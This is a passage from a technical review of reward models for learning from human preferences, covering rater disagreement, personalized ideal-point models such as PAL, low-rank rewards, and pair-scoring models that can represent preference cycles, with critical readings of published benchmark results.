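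Principal component analysis finds the ways in which responses differ, as the reward model represents them, so this result does not mean that preferences have 100 dimensions. The analysis uses products of the entries in each difference, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the difference's sign but not these products. Random labels would therefore give the same directions, apart from a correction for the average difference. Even if the first direction explained most of the variance, one criterion would not necessarily explain most preferences.

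Preferences affect the result when someone chooses weights for the directions. Luo and colleagues used five labelled comparisons to choose these weights for each of five criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour. With the smaller model, average accuracy rose from 71% for the single score to 90%. But 100 random directions weighted using the same comparisons reached 85%, so much of the gain came from information about which criterion applied. Results from the larger model are better evidence that the directions themselves help. Their directions reached 93%, compared with 84% for the single score and at most 88% for random directions.

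Some criteria also overlap. The chosen weights for storytelling and humour have a correlation of 0.87, compared with −0.35 for storytelling and scientific rigour. The five criteria may thus amount to fewer than five independent dimensions, but a single dimension would not represent them all.

### Removing inconsistent raters

If carelessness caused most disagreement, removing careless raters should make the remaining labels more reliable. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that many recorded preferences are not real preferences.

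The ratings come from PluriHarms, in which people judged how harmful various requests were. The dataset contains no model outputs (*PluriHarms*, 2026), so the raters were not comparing responses. It has 150 prompts, according to *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026).

The detailed results show a smaller effect than the headline figure suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and compared their majority labels with those of panels drawn from all raters. Labels changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels came from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 (7%) when they came from the less consistent half. The headline figure is close to the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing a random half of the raters would also change some labels,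 so the effect of inconsistency is smaller than either count suggests.

The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the two halves. The average for all raters is about midway between them, so removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It is the variance of a rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance of their scores for random prompts. Because the prompts on a theme range from benign to harmful, a rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones can count as inconsistent, while one who gives them all similar scores counts as consistent. Raters with high inconsistency also gave lower harm ratings on average. Filtering them out may therefore remove lenient or discerning raters along with careless ones.

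Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence of error from PRISM, a dataset that links each person's ratings of chatbot responses. Some people rated the same or nearly the same response to a prompt more than once. In 136 of 683 such cases (20%), their two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 large differences between ratings of identical responses and judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of them. In another 14, they thought the rater had weighed different considerations each time.

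### Noise, instructions or taste

Random error clearly causes some of the disagreement, but these studies don't show how much. Separating it from lasting differences would require repeated questions, as described earlier. PRISM comes close, but its repetitions are few and involve scores instead of choices.

Patterns in the ratings are not decisive either. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of HelpSteer2 responses had both low and high ratings for helpfulness. They also trained a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores. The distribution had separate peaks for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings, compared with 38% of responses whose ratings were within one point of each other. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text, so it can't all come from rating mistakes that are equally likely on every response, but it could come from mistakes that are more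 common when responses are hard to judge.

Poor instructions are a plausible cause of rater disagreement when a prompt is ambiguous or "quality" is undefined. Clearer instructions would probably raise agreement, but partly by choosing a criterion for the raters. For example, a strict rubric can make raters agree about length even though users still want different lengths. The ratings may then show little of the personal taste that an ideal-point model is meant to capture.

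A reward model should give similar scores to two responses that divide raters evenly, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap in scores identifies divisive pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.50. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority choice. Models that predicted a mean and variance for each response's score achieved 0.58 on HelpSteer2 and 0.62 on MultiPref, and predicted raters' choices just as accurately.

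This failure is not built into single scores, because equal scores do predict an even split.

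## Ideal-point reward models tested on RLHF data

PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, is a reward model that gives each rater an ideal point. It predicts choices well when researchers assign opposite preferences to different raters. With real raters, extra ideal points have not measurably improved its predictions, and in later tests it performed worse than a single shared reward.

### How PAL works

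*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and a response. A neural network f, the same for all raters, maps each embedding to a position in a new space, where the distance between two responses should match how different they seem to raters. Because f's input is computed from the text, f can place a response that nobody has compared, which ordinary unfolding cannot do.

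Estimating a separate ideal point for every rater would take many comparisons from each. PAL instead learns K prototype ideal points, p₁ to p_K, and describes each rater as a mixture of them:

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K,

where the weights are zero or more and add up to one. The probability of a choice then depends on squared distances, as in other ideal-point models:

P(A over B) = h(|f(x, B) − f(a)|² − |f(x, A) − f(a)|²).

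Suppose that length is the only feature, f leaves it unchanged, and the two prototypes are at 50 and 350 words. A rater with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 has an ideal length of 125 words. With the logistic curve and length in hundreds of words, this rater picks a 100-word response over a 200-word one 62% of the time. A rater with the opposite weights has an ideal length of 275 words and picks the shorter response 8% of the time.

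Training starts from random values for the network, the prototypes and the raters' weights. At each step, the program takes a batch of comparisons and computes the ideal point of the rater who made each one, then the two distances. It then adjusts the network, prototypes and weights to make the recorded choices more probable. Everyone's comparisons affect the network and the prototypes, but a rater's weights depend directly only on that rater's own choices. PAL therefore requires a record of who made each comparison, which the public HH-RLHF files don't include.

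To add a new rater, the program freezes the map and the prototypes and fits only the K weights. With two prototypes, it has to estimate only one number, so a few comparisons may be enough. Before the new rater has made any comparisons, the average weights of the known raters can serve as a first guess. But a mixture cannot go beyond its prototypes, so in the example above, no weights could represent a rater who wants 500 words.

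Chen and colleagues also prove that if f is linear and there are enough raters, the number of comparisons needed from each rater grows roughly with K. In an earlier analysis without prototypes, in *One for All*, it grew with the number of entries in the embedding. However, the new result requires a number of raters on the order of the square of the number of entries. One of the embeddings in their experiments has 768 entries, whose square is about 590,000, and the real datasets below have at most a few thousand raters.

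### Distance or direction

The version described so far is PAL-A. In PAL-B, each prototype is a function g_k that turns a prompt into a direction, and a rater's direction for that prompt is the weighted mixture

z(x) = w₁g₁(x) + … + w_K g_K(x).

The network scales f(A), the vector for response A, to length one. The rater's score for A is the dot product f(A)·z(x), which is higher when f(A) points closer to the rater's direction, z(x).

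Only PAL-A is an unfolding model in the ordinary sense, because it scores a response by its distance from a point. PAL-B has the form of a vector model whose direction changes with the prompt. But as noted earlier, the two forms coincide when every response's features have length one, so PAL-B could equally be called unfolding on a sphere, with an ideal point that moves from prompt to prompt. PAL-A keeps each rater's ideal point fixed, but its scores also depend on the prompt because its map takes the prompt and response together as input. A 50-word answer can therefore be near the ideal for one question and far from it for another.

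PAL-B's score can also be written as a weighted average of K shared scores, f(A)·g₁(x), …, f(A)·g_K(x). The same is true of PAL-A when f is linear, because averaging squared distances to several points ranks responses in the same order as the squared distance to the mean of those points. In both cases, a rater's reward combines a few shared scalar rewards using that rater's own weights. Other methods learn such combinations without ideal points, which makes them useful for comparison.

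### Tests with assigned preferences

The best-known results for PAL come from TL;DR, a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. Chen and colleagues used a version in which some raters always prefer the longer summary and the others always prefer the shorter one. The ten known raters correspond to real workers, but their choices don't reflect those workers' opinions. For the new raters, Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their comparisons to match.

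| Model | Known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-B, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| PAL-A, two prototypes | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| Personalized DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |

Personalized direct preference optimization (DPO) learns a representation of each known rater but uses one generic representation for everybody else. PAL used ten comparisons from each new rater to adapt before the test, while personalized DPO used none. The 36-point gap therefore shows the value of adapting to new raters, but it is little evidence for using ideal points to do so.

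The task is also easy once a model can adapt to each rater. A program that counted words and asked each new rater a single question would be right almost every time. A program that always chose the longer summary would be right for about 70% of the new raters without asking anything, so PAL-A's 73.4% is a weak result. Even with 100 comparisons per new rater, PAL-A reached only 74.4%. The raters in this dataset also have no ideal length, since each wants summaries either as long as possible or as short as possible. A vector model can describe those preferences, so the test cannot show the particular strength of an ideal-point model.

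An earlier version of the paper, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), describes a similar test using Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. To create disagreement, the researchers divided 234 of its users into two equal groups, one that supposedly likes cold colours and one that supposedly likes warm colours. In half of the altered pairs, they tinted the user's chosen image with a colour that the user's group likes. In the other half, they tinted the rejected image with a colour that the group dislikes. They called the result Pick-a-Filter.

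When the share of tinted pairs was largest, PAL-B predicted 95.2% of choices, and a single shared reward predicted 75.4%. A shared reward cannot use the tint well because blue marks the better image for one group and the worse image for the other. Again, a model needs only to find out which of two opposed groups a rater belongs to.

Simulations in the 2025 paper come closer to testing unfolding. Chen and colleagues simulated choices by 100 raters, each with one of three ideal points in a plane, and fitted PAL-A to them. Accuracy was 72% with one prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three, and the fitted prototypes were close to the true ideal points. PAL-A can therefore recover ideal points when the data are generated from them.

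### Tests with real raters

The 2024 preprint also fitted PAL-A to the actual choices of TL;DR's workers. One prototype, which gives everybody the same ideal point and so amounts to a scalar reward, did about as well as ten. For the ten workers with the most comparisons, the model predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. On a fuller version of the dataset, Chen and colleagues tried every number of prototypes from one to ten, and accuracy for known raters stayed between 60.7% and 61.0%.

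This null result would be stronger evidence if the model had predicted preferences more accurately. It was a small network on top of a frozen sentence encoder, and it scored about 61% overall, against 66% for an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. A model that misses much of what makes a summary good may also miss what divides raters. In the 2025 experiments, PAL-A with one frozen language model predicted only 52.9% of the length-based choices for known raters, even though the two groups differed completely. A different frozen model raised this to 73.0%, and training the language model along with the map raised it to about 90%. PAL-A can therefore miss large differences between raters because of its language model.

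On the original Pick-a-Pic images, Chen and colleagues compared PAL-B with PickScore, a non-personalized reward model with about a billion parameters. PickScore's training data overlap with more than half of the test pairs in the dataset's second version. On the remaining 7,804 pairs, PickScore scored 68.0%, while PAL-B scored 70.0% when trained on the first version and 70.5% when trained on the second. PAL-B had about 6 million trained parameters on top of a frozen image model. But it used only one prototype here, so every user had the same reward. The gain of about two points is evidence that a scalar reward can be trained well with few trained parameters, but it does not show whether personal ideal points help.

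### Did the rubrics remove the disagreement?

Chen and colleagues blame the data. The TL;DR researchers gave workers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed often enough with the researchers' own answers. Pick-a-Pic users also received instructions on what to look for, and they disagreed on only 701 (5.6%) of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one user judged.

If the 5.6% disagreement rate is right, personalization could hardly have helped on Pick-a-Pic. If two users judged each of those pairs, a perfect shared score would be wrong about one user in each of the 701 disagreements, or 2.8% of all choices. PAL is wrong about 30% of choices, so nearly all of its errors must come from something other than disagreement between users. But the 5.6% figure looks odd, because the validation and test sets contain another 2,714 pairs with several judgements and no disagreements, where that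 rate would give about 150. Chance cannot explain the difference, so the sets probably used different rules for including these pairs. The true rate of disagreement may be higher than 5.6%.

The alternative explanation is that ideal points add little even when raters differ. Testing PAL on raters who worked without a strict rubric would distinguish the two explanations. PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100, is suitable because its participants came from varied backgrounds and often discussed values or controversial subjects. If rubrics were the only obstacle, PAL should beat a shared reward on PRISM.

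*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several personalized reward models on PRISM and on TL;DR with its real choices. It is the fairest comparison so far because most of the models used the same embedding. Each model trained on data from half of the raters, then adapted to the other half, who were new to it, from a small number of comparisons. The table gives average accuracy over all raters, with up to 150 training comparisons per training rater on TL;DR.

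| Model | What differs between raters | PRISM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | nothing | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| PAL | mix of prototypes | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | mix of shared rewards | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | mix of shared rewards, with a learned starting point | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embedding | the same | 65.3% | 69.7% |

PAL scored about three points below Bradley-Terry on PRISM and more than one point below it on TL;DR, which suggests that the rubric explanation is incomplete. PRISM's raters may still have different tastes. The other methods hardly beat the shared reward either, and the average rater contributed only about six conversations, half of which were used for testing. That may be too little data to learn personal tastes.

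PAL's deficit is harder to explain by similarity among raters. With one prototype, PAL is a shared reward, and a flexible enough map can match any set of scores that Bradley-Terry learns. If raters were alike, extra prototypes would be useless, but that alone wouldn't push accuracy below the baseline. The deficit more likely comes from fitting, either because sparse data led PAL to the wrong weights or because PAL is hard to train. Chen and colleagues say that PAL-A may need extra engineering effort to work well.

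### Low-rank and meta-learned rewards

LoRe, the third model in the table, learns a few shared rewards and gives each rater a weighted combination of them. It is called low-rank because a table of every rater's score for every response could be rebuilt from a few columns. PAL-B has the same structure, but its weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. LoRe scored 1.5 points higher than PAL on PRISM and 2.1 points higher on TL;DR, so these restrictions did not help here, though Cai and colleagues may also have been able to tune one method better than the other.

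Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling also uses weighted combinations of shared rewards, but trains them differently. Training repeatedly simulates adapting to a new rater. The method fits the weights to a tenth of one rater's comparisons, tests the predictions on the rest, and adjusts the shared rewards and starting weights to improve predictions after later fits. It also emphasizes raters whose choices it predicts badly.

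The practice seems to matter most. Without it, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.8% to 63.1% for known raters, about the level of LoRe. Using more than two shared rewards made almost no difference, much as extra prototypes did not improve PAL. The lead over Bradley-Terry with the older embedding is only half a point on PRISM and just over one point on TL;DR. The small gain from adapting to individuals on TL;DR suggests that its rubric did not erase personal differences altogether.

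Two other papers report worse results for PAL, but their tests are weaker. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used subsets of PRISM and Chatbot Arena that earlier researchers had selected because personalization seemed likely to help. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, PAL scored 56.7% on PRISM, against 63.3% for Bradley-Terry, and 57.3% on Chatbot Arena, against 67.2%. The Bradley-Terry model had the advantage of training on the data from before the selection. Two other personalized models did almost as badly as PAL, which suggests a shared handicap rather than a fault in ideal points. The paper doesn't specify which variant of PAL it used.

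P-GenRM reads a few of a rater's past choices, writes a description of what the rater seems to want along with a scoring scheme, and scores new responses by that scheme. It uses no map of responses. It reached 65.3% on the PRISM subset. Averaging eight such schemes gave 65.8%, sixteen gave 66.7%, and eight plus four based on similar raters gave 67.5%. Borrowing from similar raters, which is also the purpose of PAL's prototypes, may therefore help even without ideal points, although the difference between the last two figures is about the size of the uncertainty in each.

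In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), PAL scored 49% to 51% on three groups of questions, no better than guessing, while Bradley-Terry scored 58% to 61%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, one to satisfy a user's stated requirements and one to avoid satisfying them, so the benchmark doesn't use choices that people made between two responses. Each user also has only one question, so PAL had no earlier comparisons from which to learn that user's weights, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt the method. The result is therefore weak evidence about how PAL works when it has the data it was designed for.

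### Separating distance from personalization

None of these comparisons shows whether distance to a point is a better form for a reward than direction, because they change many things at once. The nearest thing to a direct test is PAL-A against PAL-B, and PAL-B did better each time:

| Test | PAL-A | PAL-B |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned length preferences, known raters | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Assigned length preferences, new raters | 73.4% | 91.6% |
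| First version of Pick-a-Pic, one prototype | 69.3% | 71.1% |

PAL-A and PAL-B differ in more than their formulas. PAL-A uses an ideal point that stays the same across prompts, whereas PAL-B uses a direction that depends on the prompt. PAL-A also mixes its prototypes before applying the map, and PAL-B mixes them after. If the map is nonlinear, a rater halfway between two prototypes in PAL-A can be mapped to a point far from both, which might explain why PAL-A adapted so poorly to new raters. As noted above, preferences for the longest or shortest summary are also better represented by a direction than by a point.

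A cleaner experiment would train PAL-A with and without a single term of its score, keeping the map, the prototypes and the data identical. Like any squared distance, the score is a vector model plus a term shared by all raters, here −|f(x, A)|², and this shared term is the one to remove. The raters should be people who plausibly prefer a particular amount of something, such as length or warmth, and the test should include responses above and below that amount. Some of those responses should be longer or warmer than any in the training data, because the two versions would disagree most there.

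### What fitted ideal points would predict about cycles

The results above are all accuracies on single comparisons, which provide little information about cycles. Two groups with opposite tastes, as in the length test, can make a shared score fail without producing any cycle. A fitted PAL model gives each response a separate score for each rater, so a researcher could use it to count the predicted votes on each pair and list the sets of three responses where the predicted majorities form a cycle.

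With two prototypes, PAL-B cannot produce a cycle in majority preferences if the number of raters is odd and each rater picks the response with the higher score. The model describes each rater by one number, the weight w on the first prototype, and each response's score is a linear function of w. The score lines for two responses cross at most once, so the raters who prefer A to B all lie on one side of some value of w. The rater with the middle value of w is therefore in the majority on every vote. The majority's preferences match that rater's, which are ordered by score and so cannot form a cycle. The same argument applies to two-prototype PAL-A with a linear map, in any number of dimensions.

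PAL's strongest results, on assigned length preferences, came from a model with two prototypes. That model could not have represented a between-rater cycle if there had been one, except for weak cycles that random error can create when the groups are unequal. Three prototypes are enough to represent such a cycle. For example, placing them at the ideal points of the three raters in the earlier example, (1, 0), (4, 2) and (1, 2), reproduces the two-to-one cycle among A, B and C.

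Checking such predictions would require different data. PRISM's comparisons come from scores out of 100, so one rater's choices on a prompt cannot form a cycle, and because participants hold their own conversations, other raters seldom judge the same responses. A proper test would be to fit the ideal points on one set of prompts, then use them to predict which groups of three responses to other prompts should produce a cycle. The same raters would then vote on all three pairs in each group. If cycles appeared more often in the predicted groups than in the others, that would be much better evidence for ideal points than another percentage point of accuracy.

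## Models that score pairs instead of single responses

A pair-scoring model predicts a choice from both responses together, so it can represent stronger cycles than any population of individually consistent raters could produce. The most direct version is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and predicts which one the rater will pick. It can account for an error in one response that the other exposes. But it is slow to run on many candidates, and its prediction may change when the two responses swap places. Other pair-scoring models restrict how the responses interact, so they need less computation and are easier to analyse.

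### Blades, chests and salient features

In 2016 Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed the blade-chest model for games and sports, where one player's strengths may happen to suit another's weaknesses. Each player has a list of numbers for attack, the blade, and another for defence, the chest. The log odds of A beating B are

blade(A)·chest(B) − blade(B)·chest(A).

Another version uses squared distances, so A does well when its blade is close to B's chest. This resembles unfolding, except that the target depends on the opponent.

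The salient-features model, which Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano proposed in 2020, keeps ordinary criteria and weights, but the criteria that count depend on the pair. One version counts only the criteria on which the two options differ most. Suppose that only the largest gap counts, and that the ratings for accuracy, clarity and brevity are 3, 2, 1 for response A, 2, 1, 3 for B and 1, 3, 2 for C. B then beats A on brevity, C beats B on clarity, and A beats C on accuracy, each by two points. If these leads are log odds, each choice has a probability of 0.88, and no mixture of transitive raters can produce a cycle that strong.

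The model needs only one weight per criterion and a rule for selecting criteria, so it can make predictions about new pairs. However, someone has to measure the criteria first, which is harder for text than for products with listed features.

### The General Preference Model

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to turn each response into a short list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest case A has two numbers, A₁ and A₂, and the log odds of choosing A over B are

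s(A, B) = A₁B₂ − A₂B₁.

This is the blade-chest formula with one number for the blade and one for the chest, except that the network computes both from the text, so it can score new responses. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the result, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities of A over B and B over A always add up to one. With a classifier that reads both texts, they may not add up to one, even if its training data present the responses in random order.

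Geometrically, the formula equals the length of A times the length of B times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. So A beats B if B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A.

Now place three vectors of length one 120° apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.866) and C at (−0.5, −0.866). Then

s(A, B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866,

and s(B, C) and s(C, A) have the same value because each step is the same turn. Each response beats the next with probability σ(0.866), or 0.704. The three probabilities add up to 2.11, so this cycle breaks the triangle inequality and no mixture of transitive raters could produce it.

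With vectors of length one, the log odds cannot exceed 1, so no probability could exceed 0.73. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the log odds by 0.1 during training. This raises the log odds in the example to 8.66 and the probability to 0.9998, so the model can represent cycles of nearly certain choices.

A Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the first number in each vector is the response's score and the second is always 1, since the formula then gives r(A) − r(B). More generally, the preferences are transitive if all the vectors fit within a single half-turn around the origin. A cycle among three responses requires their vectors to surround the origin.

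For longer vectors, the model treats each successive pair of numbers as a separate plane, applies the formula in each plane, and adds the results. Another part of the network uses the prompt to set a weight for each plane. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes may come to represent different aspects of preference, such as helpfulness or style.

They also prove that the model can reproduce any table of log odds if each response's vector contains enough numbers. For an even number of responses, each vector needs at most as many numbers as there are responses. For three responses, two numbers per vector are enough if the vectors can have any magnitude. In Xing's example, where the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly ranks B above A, the vectors (1, 0) for A, (5, 0.4) for B and (0, 0.4) for C give exactly the right log odds: 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. Because two-number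 vectors can fit any three log odds, a good fit to three responses is not evidence of a cycle.

### Why the cost grows linearly

A classifier that reads pairs needs 435 runs to compare 30 candidates, or twice as many if it reads each pair in both orders. The General Preference Model runs the language model only once per response and stores a vector for each. Comparing every pair still takes 435 products of these vectors, but with eight numbers per vector, each product needs only a handful of multiplications. This computation is negligible compared with one pass through a language model with billions of parameters.

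Finding a response's average log odds against a group takes even less computation. The formula is linear in each vector, so this average equals the response's log odds against the group's average vector. In the 120° example, the average vector is (0, 0), so every response's average log odds are zero.

The drawback is that the network computes each vector without seeing the other response, so a few numbers have to capture everything about A that could matter in any comparison. If A contains a wrong date that raters notice only when they see the correct one beside it, A's vector must already encode the mistake, whereas a classifier can compare the two dates directly.

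### Adding a score for a clear winner

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response, W, beats all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that a General Preference Model with two numbers per response cannot represent this. If the two numbers are the coordinates of a point, the cycle requires A, B and C to surround the origin. But W beats all three only if they lie within the half-turn anticlockwise from W, and then they cannot surround the origin. Four numbers per response are enough, because two can represent the cycle and the other two can represent W's advantage.

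The theorem also states that, however many planes the model has, there are some cycles in which no response can beat every member. The proof shows this only for vectors that are fixed in advance and give each response in the cycle the same position in every plane. W's log odds against the members of the cycle then add up to zero, so W cannot beat them all. A model trained on comparisons that include W could learn different vectors, and the four-number solution works for a cycle of any length.

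The paper's alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score:

log odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + s(A, B).

If W has a score of 3, the others have scores of zero, and W has the same vector as A, then W beats A with probability 0.95, B with probability 0.98 and C with probability 0.89. The cycle among A, B and C is unchanged. Any response can become a clear winner if its lead in score exceeds the largest possible value of the cyclic term. In practice the model keeps scores within a fixed range, which has to be wide enough to allow that lead.

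Mathematically, the hybrid is a General Preference Model with an extra plane that holds the score and a constant. A model with four unrestricted numbers can therefore represent everything that a hybrid with two cyclic numbers can. If the hybrid predicts better, the likely reason is that clear winners are easier to learn when they have their own term.

The two terms don't cleanly separate the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences. The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average zero, and in one trained model their average was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half the length of a single vector. The second term then gives some responses higher average log odds than others, so it also helps to rank them, and its size doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

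Okahara and colleagues use the Hodge decomposition to separate the part of the comparisons that single scores can explain from the cyclic part. Their statistical model pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it, and can explain some of it using measured attributes of the pair. They applied the model to two datasets on dominance among animals. Using it on language model responses would require many comparisons among the same few responses, which RLHF datasets rarely contain.

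### Results on constructed cycles

To test whether their model can learn cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built examples from UltraFeedback, in which GPT models rate responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They switched the criterion from one pair of responses to the next so that the preferences formed a cycle. Each of the four resulting datasets leaves out one criterion and contains between 216 and 363 instances.

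| Criterion left out | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 62.4% | 100% |
| Honesty | 61.6% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Helpfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Bradley-Terry was at chance on only one dataset, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as performing like a random guess. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right. So if the test covers every pair equally, single scores can reach at most about 67% accuracy, and the other three results are close to that.

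The perfect scores are evidence that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, but not that it can find them in new data. Training made 50 passes through each small dataset, and the test used different pairs from the same dataset. The circular choices also did not come from people.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that cycles can occur in UltraFeedback without a change of criteria. In their main example, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi. They suggest that A beats B on accuracy, B beats C because C describes a different institution, and C beats A because C is more thorough. But in the ratings they print, B scores higher than A for truthfulness, and the totals over the four criteria are 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C. An equally weighted sum ranks them C, A, B. Their explanation also refers to "some evaluators" and "others", so even if people did choose this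 way, the cycle could come from combining the choices of raters who are each consistent.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds a fourth response that beats the other three. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, levelled off, then rose towards 100%. A model that had learned to recognize the winner but still guessed within the cycle would plateau at about 75%, since it would get the three pairs that include the winner right and half of the other three. The hybrid learned the winner faster and finished with higher accuracy than a General Preference Model with four numbers. The two-number version failed to learn the cycle, consistent with the theorem.

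### Small gains on ordinary benchmarks

The advantage is much smaller on benchmarks that were not designed to contain cycles. The table shows the average accuracy of reward models built from the language models Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first column comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, which retrained every model.

| Model | RewardBench, Gemma, original | RewardBench, Gemma, retrained | RewardBench 2, Gemma | RewardBench 2, Llama |
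|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.85% | 79.76% | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, two numbers | 80.33% | 80.99% | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, four numbers | 80.43% | 80.79% | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, two numbers plus a score | not tested | 82.20% | 57.63% | 70.95% |

On RewardBench 2 with Gemma, the hybrid scores 1.23 points higher than the better General Preference Model and 1.70 points higher than Bradley-Terry. With Llama, its lead over Bradley-Terry is 0.85 points. The General Preference Model has no consistent advantage over Bradley-Terry on this benchmark, so the ability to represent cycles is not enough to improve accuracy.

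These benchmarks don't test whether a model can predict cycles. RewardBench tests whether it picks the better of two responses, and most of RewardBench 2 tests whether it picks the correct one of four. In principle, a model that gives each response a single score could get every question right. A cyclic term could still help indirectly if it absorbed inconsistent choices in the training data that would otherwise distort the scores. But any improvement might instead come from the extra outputs making the network easier to train.

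Retraining the Bradley-Terry baseline is the most informative control so far. It reduced the two-number General Preference Model's gain on RewardBench from 5.5 points to 1.2, so most of the original gain came from a weak baseline. The retrained baseline may have been stronger because it also divided its score differences by 0.1, a step missing from the loss that Zhang and colleagues gave for the original baseline.

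A better control would be a scalar model that has the same number of extra outputs but combines them into one score before comparing responses. Such a model would have similar capacity but could not represent a cycle. Neither paper includes this control or counts how often its trained model predicts a cycle among ordinary responses.

The remaining gains are also close to the size of unexplained variation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tests twelve versions of the hybrid that each lack one component, such as the prompt-dependent weights. Removing a component changed average accuracy by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, and three of the twelve versions did better than the full model. The paper also cites the hybrid's success on questions with several correct answers as evidence of robustness. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% on these questions and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53%, which correspond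 to 76 and 75 correct out of 102.

Results are similarly mixed when these reward models are used to train language models. Zhang and colleagues compared the General Preference Model with Bradley-Terry in twelve matched settings on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Training with the General Preference Model produced a higher win rate in all twelve, but also longer responses. When adjusted for length, its win rate was lower than Bradley-Terry's in ten settings.

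In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, the best training schedule used little of the cyclic term. With the Llama reward model, the schedule doubled the weight of the ordinary score in the first of three rounds and gave the cyclic term no weight. The cyclic term's weight then rose to 0.29 in the second round and 0.42 in the third. This schedule achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9%, compared with 40.6% when both terms had full weight throughout. Reversing the schedule to favour the cyclic term gave 38.7%. The ordinary score therefore seems to contribute more than the cyclic term, though the schedule also changed the overall strength of the training signal.

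### Mixtures of several orderings

A model can also represent a cycle by switching between several rankings instead of scoring pairs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on the choices of seven language models. Each language model compared every pair among 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. To separate preferences from habits, the researchers used four wordings of each question, both orders of presentation and random labels.

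The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single set of scores with random error would allow, even within one wording and order. That doesn't require a cycle, as Xing's example shows. To explain the violations, the researchers supposed that each comparison begins with a random draw from up to five sets of scores:

P(A over B) = π₁P₁(A over B) + … + π₅P₅(A over B),

where πₖ is the probability of drawing set k, and Pₖ is a Bradley-Terry model with some chance of a coin toss. PAL blends its prototypes into one ideal point per rater, which rules out a cycle within a rater. Here the draw changes from one comparison to the next, so a single language model can have circular majority choices.

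The researchers then held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted these choices as well as or better than one set of scores, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is better evidence than a close fit to the training data, since five sets of scores will always fit more closely than one. But the researchers didn't test the General Preference Model or any other pair-scoring model, which might have predicted the choices just as well.

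A mixture of orderings obeys the triangle inequality, so unlike a model that scores pairs, it could not reproduce the strong cycle in the 120° example. When choices satisfy the inequality, a mixture is the more cautious explanation because it doesn't assume that how someone values a response depends on the other option.

Several orderings can result from systematic errors as well as from different values. In two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, with weights of 29% and 12%, Denver ranks as the third largest of 50 cities, while in the main ordering it ranks 41st. Its correct rank is 19th. City populations have a correct order, so these inconsistencies are errors, but they are systematic enough to look like a second point of view. For moral dilemmas, pooled human choices divided into one ordering that mostly favoured sparing children and pregnant women (59%), another that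 favoured people of high status (26%), and a third with the remaining weight. These could be real differences in values between people.

### What to train towards without a single score

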